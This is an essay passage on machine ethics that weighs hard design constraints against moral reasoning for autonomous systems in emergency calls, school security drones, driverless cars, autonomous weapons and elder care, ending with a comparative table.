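Both sides of the argument about moral machines cite Corti, software that alerts emergency dispatchers to signs of cardiac arrest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use it as an example of software without a moral role. The Andersons reply in Poulsen and colleagues' paper that the machines they consider inevitable act on their own, and Corti doesn't. Ben Byford, who co-wrote the paper, welcomes Corti as a good collaboration between people and software within a narrow task.

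The evidence on Corti is better than on most systems in this debate. In 2019 Blomberg and colleagues ran it on recordings of about 108,000 calls to Copenhagen's emergency line. It recognised 84% of the cardiac arrests, compared with 73% for the dispatchers. About four out of five of its alerts were false, which would be intolerable in a robot that used force at every alarm, but here a false alert only leads the dispatcher to ask a question, such as whether the patient is breathing.

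Blomberg and colleagues then ran a trial, published in 2021, that randomised whether dispatchers received an alert when the software detected a cardiac arrest. Among these calls, dispatchers recognised 93% of confirmed arrests with alerts and 91% without, a difference small enough to be chance. False alerts did little harm because a person stayed in charge, but that doesn't mean the alerts saved lives.

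Constraints are enough for Corti in its current form. Its makers can leave out any function that sends an ambulance, refuses one or ends a call. If it stays silent, the dispatcher carries on as usual, and the caller can correct a mistake immediately. The main risk of inaction is that dispatchers might come to take its silence to mean that the patient's heart is fine.

This would change if a city let the software act alone. During a flood, 40 callers might be waiting with no dispatcher free, and the software might have to decide who gets the next ambulance. The health service could still set and publish the order of priority in advance, so that the software wouldn't have to work out whose life mattered more.

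### Schools: drones against gunmen

Campus Guardian Angel is a system of indoor drones made by Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas. When a teacher presses an alert button, pilots in Austin fly the drones out of boxes in the school's corridors, aiming to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. According to The Washington Times (2025), the pilot would first tell the attacker through a loudspeaker to drop the gun, then use sirens, pepper balls and flash-bang grenades, and finally ram him with a drone.

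The programme has started, though more slowly than its supporters hoped. Deltona High School in Florida was the first to install the system, at the end of the last school year, and Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) still described it in October as the first school to try the idea. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) counted nine schools in July: three in Florida, one in Colorado and five in Georgia, which had not yet chosen its schools. WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reports that workers were finishing the installation at the three Florida schools as term began. Deltona had 13 boxes of three drones each, in places like the cafeteria and gym, and the company said it wasn't trying to protect the whole building. Florida has already approved another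 $564,000. As of July, nobody had used the drones against a real gunman.

The dispute over these drones is about which options their pilots should have, since the drones don't reason about ethics and nobody in the debate wants them to. According to FindLaw, people allegedly discussed adding Tasers and pellet guns, but the school refused because they might hit the wrong person. If so, the school imposed a design constraint that prevents a pilot from firing a Taser in a panic.

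The options that remain are still dangerous. The Washington Times gives each drone's weight as 4 to 6 pounds, and the Inquirer gives the ramming speed as 60 miles an hour. A five-pound drone at that speed carries about

½ × 2.3 × 27² ≈ 840 joules

which is more than five times the energy of the patrol robot at walking pace. The company calls the system nonlethal, but a blow like that to a child's head could kill. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told the Inquirer he feared that pilots might target a fleeing student, or mistake a police officer for the gunman, especially after a false alarm.

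The company's answer is human control, and in 2025 it said that only a sworn school officer could authorise force. But its tactical chief, Bill King, told ClickOrlando (2026) that if a gunman were firing into classrooms, "we escalate a lot faster". An officer running towards the shots would have seconds to understand a video feed from someone else's drone, and little chance to think before deciding. The drones' purpose is also unclear. The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, said they wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if a student pulled a knife.

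The best argument for the drones is that doing nothing during a school shooting could be terrible. Marston says most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, before police usually arrive. It is less clear whether the drones would help. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, reports that they can't get through closed doors, and that several teachers may press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to locate the gunman. Michael Dorn, who has testified as an expert in trials over school shootings, told her the idea rests on assumptions that don't match how attacks unfold.

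Florida's evaluation is unlikely to settle this. The state will count violent incidents, measure response times and ask people whether they feel safer. The Washington Post's tracker, which the Inquirer cites, lists 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year. At that rate, with roughly 100,000 public schools in the country, nine average schools would have one shooting between them about every 700 years. Evaluators would learn more from drills with actors and false alarms, particularly if they counted how often a pilot targeted the wrong person.

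EFF regards the drones as weapons and fears they will help normalize armed police drones. A school that wants the speed without the weapons could buy drones with only a camera, loudspeaker, siren and lights, and cap their speed near people. If it insists on pepper gel, it could keep the release disconnected until an officer unlocks it. Either choice might lead to more deaths in a real attack. But pupils would be around the drones every day, and if a pilot mistakes a girl for a gunman, she has no way to object before the gel hits her.

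### Driving: the car that has to break a rule

A driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h when a child runs into the road 12 metres ahead. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car hits the child at about 29 km/h. The oncoming lane is empty, but a solid line separates it from the car's own. If the designers have made it impossible for the car to cross solid lines, it stays in its lane and hits the child.

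No person can intervene in time, because the car covers the 12 metres in about a second. In Poulsen and colleagues, Byford cites research suggesting that passengers cannot be relied on to stay alert, and he concludes that it may be safer never to hand control to them at short notice. Stopping is not a safe default at this speed either, because the car is already braking as hard as it can.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues use a car of this kind to illustrate the limits of fixed rules, but the example is mainly an argument against treating every traffic rule as absolute. The designers could rank "don't hit anyone" above "don't cross the line", just as a patrol robot's filter can rank a person's space above its geofence. In 2017, engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published formal driving rules. One of them requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing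 another.

The words "without causing another one" keep that duty manageable, because the car has to check distances and speeds to see whether the other lane is free, rather than compare the child's life with anyone else's. If a motorcyclist is coming the other way, the duty no longer applies and the car brakes in its lane. Rosas would take the rules for such dilemmas from the law, so that legislators compare the lives in advance.

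Someone who wants moral reasoning in cars could fairly object that this is too rigid, since the motorcyclist might only have to brake hard, and swerving would then plainly be right. But the car would need a reliable estimate of the risk to both people in a fraction of a second, and better moral reasoning wouldn't provide one. Byford wants research on moral machines for cars to continue because the alternatives seem worse to him. His evidence is that people are slow, which supports automatic decisions of some kind but is compatible with ranked constraints.

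Hutler and colleagues also argue that people may hand a task to an autonomous robot only if they reasonably believe that it will keep to their own obligations. If Atticus's car runs over Betty's foot, he can't excuse himself by saying that the car followed different principles. They admit that this condition may be very hard to meet, since few owners could find out how their car ranks its rules. Publishing the ranking would help, and would give Betty something to contest in court.

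### War: the UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. At a conference in Geneva that began on November 16, 2026, they considered a proposal from Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating a treaty. The convention has 128 member countries and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations.

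ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no promise that it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. The group counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement. Its director told Newsweek that only about a dozen oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

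Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that people can't adequately understand, predict or control. The ban on targeting people would be easier to turn into a design constraint. For instance, an engineer could build a weapon that fires only at incoming missiles, and testers could try to make it fire at a dummy. A rule that protected only civilians would require the weapon to distinguish a farmer with a spade from a soldier with a rifle. The ban on unpredictable weapons would restrict moral reasoning, because a weapon that worked out its own ethics in each new situation would be hard to predict.

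Arkin's governor represents the opposite view, that a weapon could apply the laws of war itself. His evidence came from simulations in which the weapon identified its targets correctly. Governments that resist a treaty need not share his confidence. ABC News attributes their position to a wish for more freedom to develop such weapons, which is a reason to refuse any kind of limit.

Holding fire by default protects the people a weapon might hit, but it can endanger the troops the weapon supports. An army under attack may lose soldiers if its drones stop whenever the enemy jams their radio link, so commanders have a strong motive to let the drones continue without the person who was supposed to decide whether to fire. But a death can't be reversed, and firing on a crowd by mistake is far worse than missing a tank. That favours constraints on targets, with people deciding on any attack that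 might kill someone.

A treaty would be a use rule, with governments as the users. It would be much stronger if it required weapons to be built without the forbidden function, because inspectors could then check for compliance before a war, without waiting for evidence from casualties. Even this would be difficult to verify, since a software update could restore the function overnight.

### Reasoning among the options that constraints leave open

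Many designers can combine constraints and moral reasoning in one robot. In a mixed design, such as Poulsen's wheelchair, the robot reasons only among the actions its constraints allow.

Poulsen calls his version "limited moral freedom". He would let a robot make ethical decisions only in situations its designers have chosen beforehand, and only where those decisions can't interfere with its safety measures or its main task. The Andersons' medication reminder is a modest working example, because it weighs duties but can choose only among harmless kinds of action.

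Suppose a care robot finds a woman with mild dementia putting on her coat at three on a winter morning. Its designers have prevented it from locking the door or holding her back, but it can talk to her, switch on the lights, phone her son or call for help. Moral reasoning may help it choose well among these options. Talking to her may be enough if she often sits on the porch when she can't sleep, but the robot should phone her son if she got lost last week.

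The constraints limit the damage that bad judgement can do. As long as they hold, the robot can do no worse than the worst action they permit, however confused or corrupted its reasoning becomes. Testers can concentrate on that limit, and the maker can promise it in writing. Within the limit, the robot can adapt to the person in a way that no list of rules would allow.

The ceiling also limits how much good the robot can do. If the woman walks out and nobody answers the phone, the robot can't stop her, and she may freeze. Her family and her doctor should know this when they accept the robot.

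Harmless actions can also add up to a harmful pattern. One reminder is kind, but one every ten minutes adds up to 48 over an eight-hour night. A patrol robot that is allowed to follow people from two metres away could follow the same teenager every evening. Designers therefore need to limit totals, such as three reminders a night, as well as single acts. They also need to check who receives which option, because a robot can discriminate even when every action it takes is permitted.

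Constraints and moral reasoning both fail if the robot doesn't detect the situation. If the camera misses the woman at the door, a separate door sensor would help more than a better theory of autonomy.

The last risk is that after the robot has chosen sensibly for a year, the buyer will want to let it lock the door. The robot's record covers only choices among harmless options, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would use the power to confine someone. Each added option therefore needs its own trials.

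### The domains compared

The table applies the five questions to the systems above and to police robots. The last column gives the arrangement that the answers favour.

| Domain | Can designers list the forbidden acts? | Is there a safe default? | Can it reach a person in time? | How bad is wrongful inaction? | Can the affected person contest it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care: medication reminders | Yes, such as forcing or hiding a pill | Yes: remind again, then call | Usually | Slight for a vitamin, grave for a heart drug | Yes, if her mind is clear | Reasoning among harmless options |
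| Emergency calls: Corti | Yes: sending or refusing an ambulance, ending a call | Yes: the dispatcher carries on | Yes, one is on the line | Grave, but the dispatcher is still listening | Yes, during the call | Constraints |
| Schools: anti-gunman drones | Weapons, yes; hitting the wrong person, no | Yes: hover, film and sound the siren | A pilot, yes; an officer, barely | Possibly many deaths | No | No weapons, or force only when an officer unlocks it |
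| Driving | Mostly, with exceptions | At low speed | No | Possibly a death | Only afterwards | Ranked constraints |
| War | Targeting people, yes; targeting civilians, no | Holding fire, though troops may pay for it | Often, unless the link fails | Grave for troops under attack | No | Constraints on targets; people decide on attacks that might kill |
| Policing | Weapons and contact, yes; unjustified force, no | Usually: stop and call, but not in doorways or on stairs | Usually on patrol, less often in a shooting | Slight on patrol, grave in a shooting | Rarely on the spot | Constraints; people decide on force |
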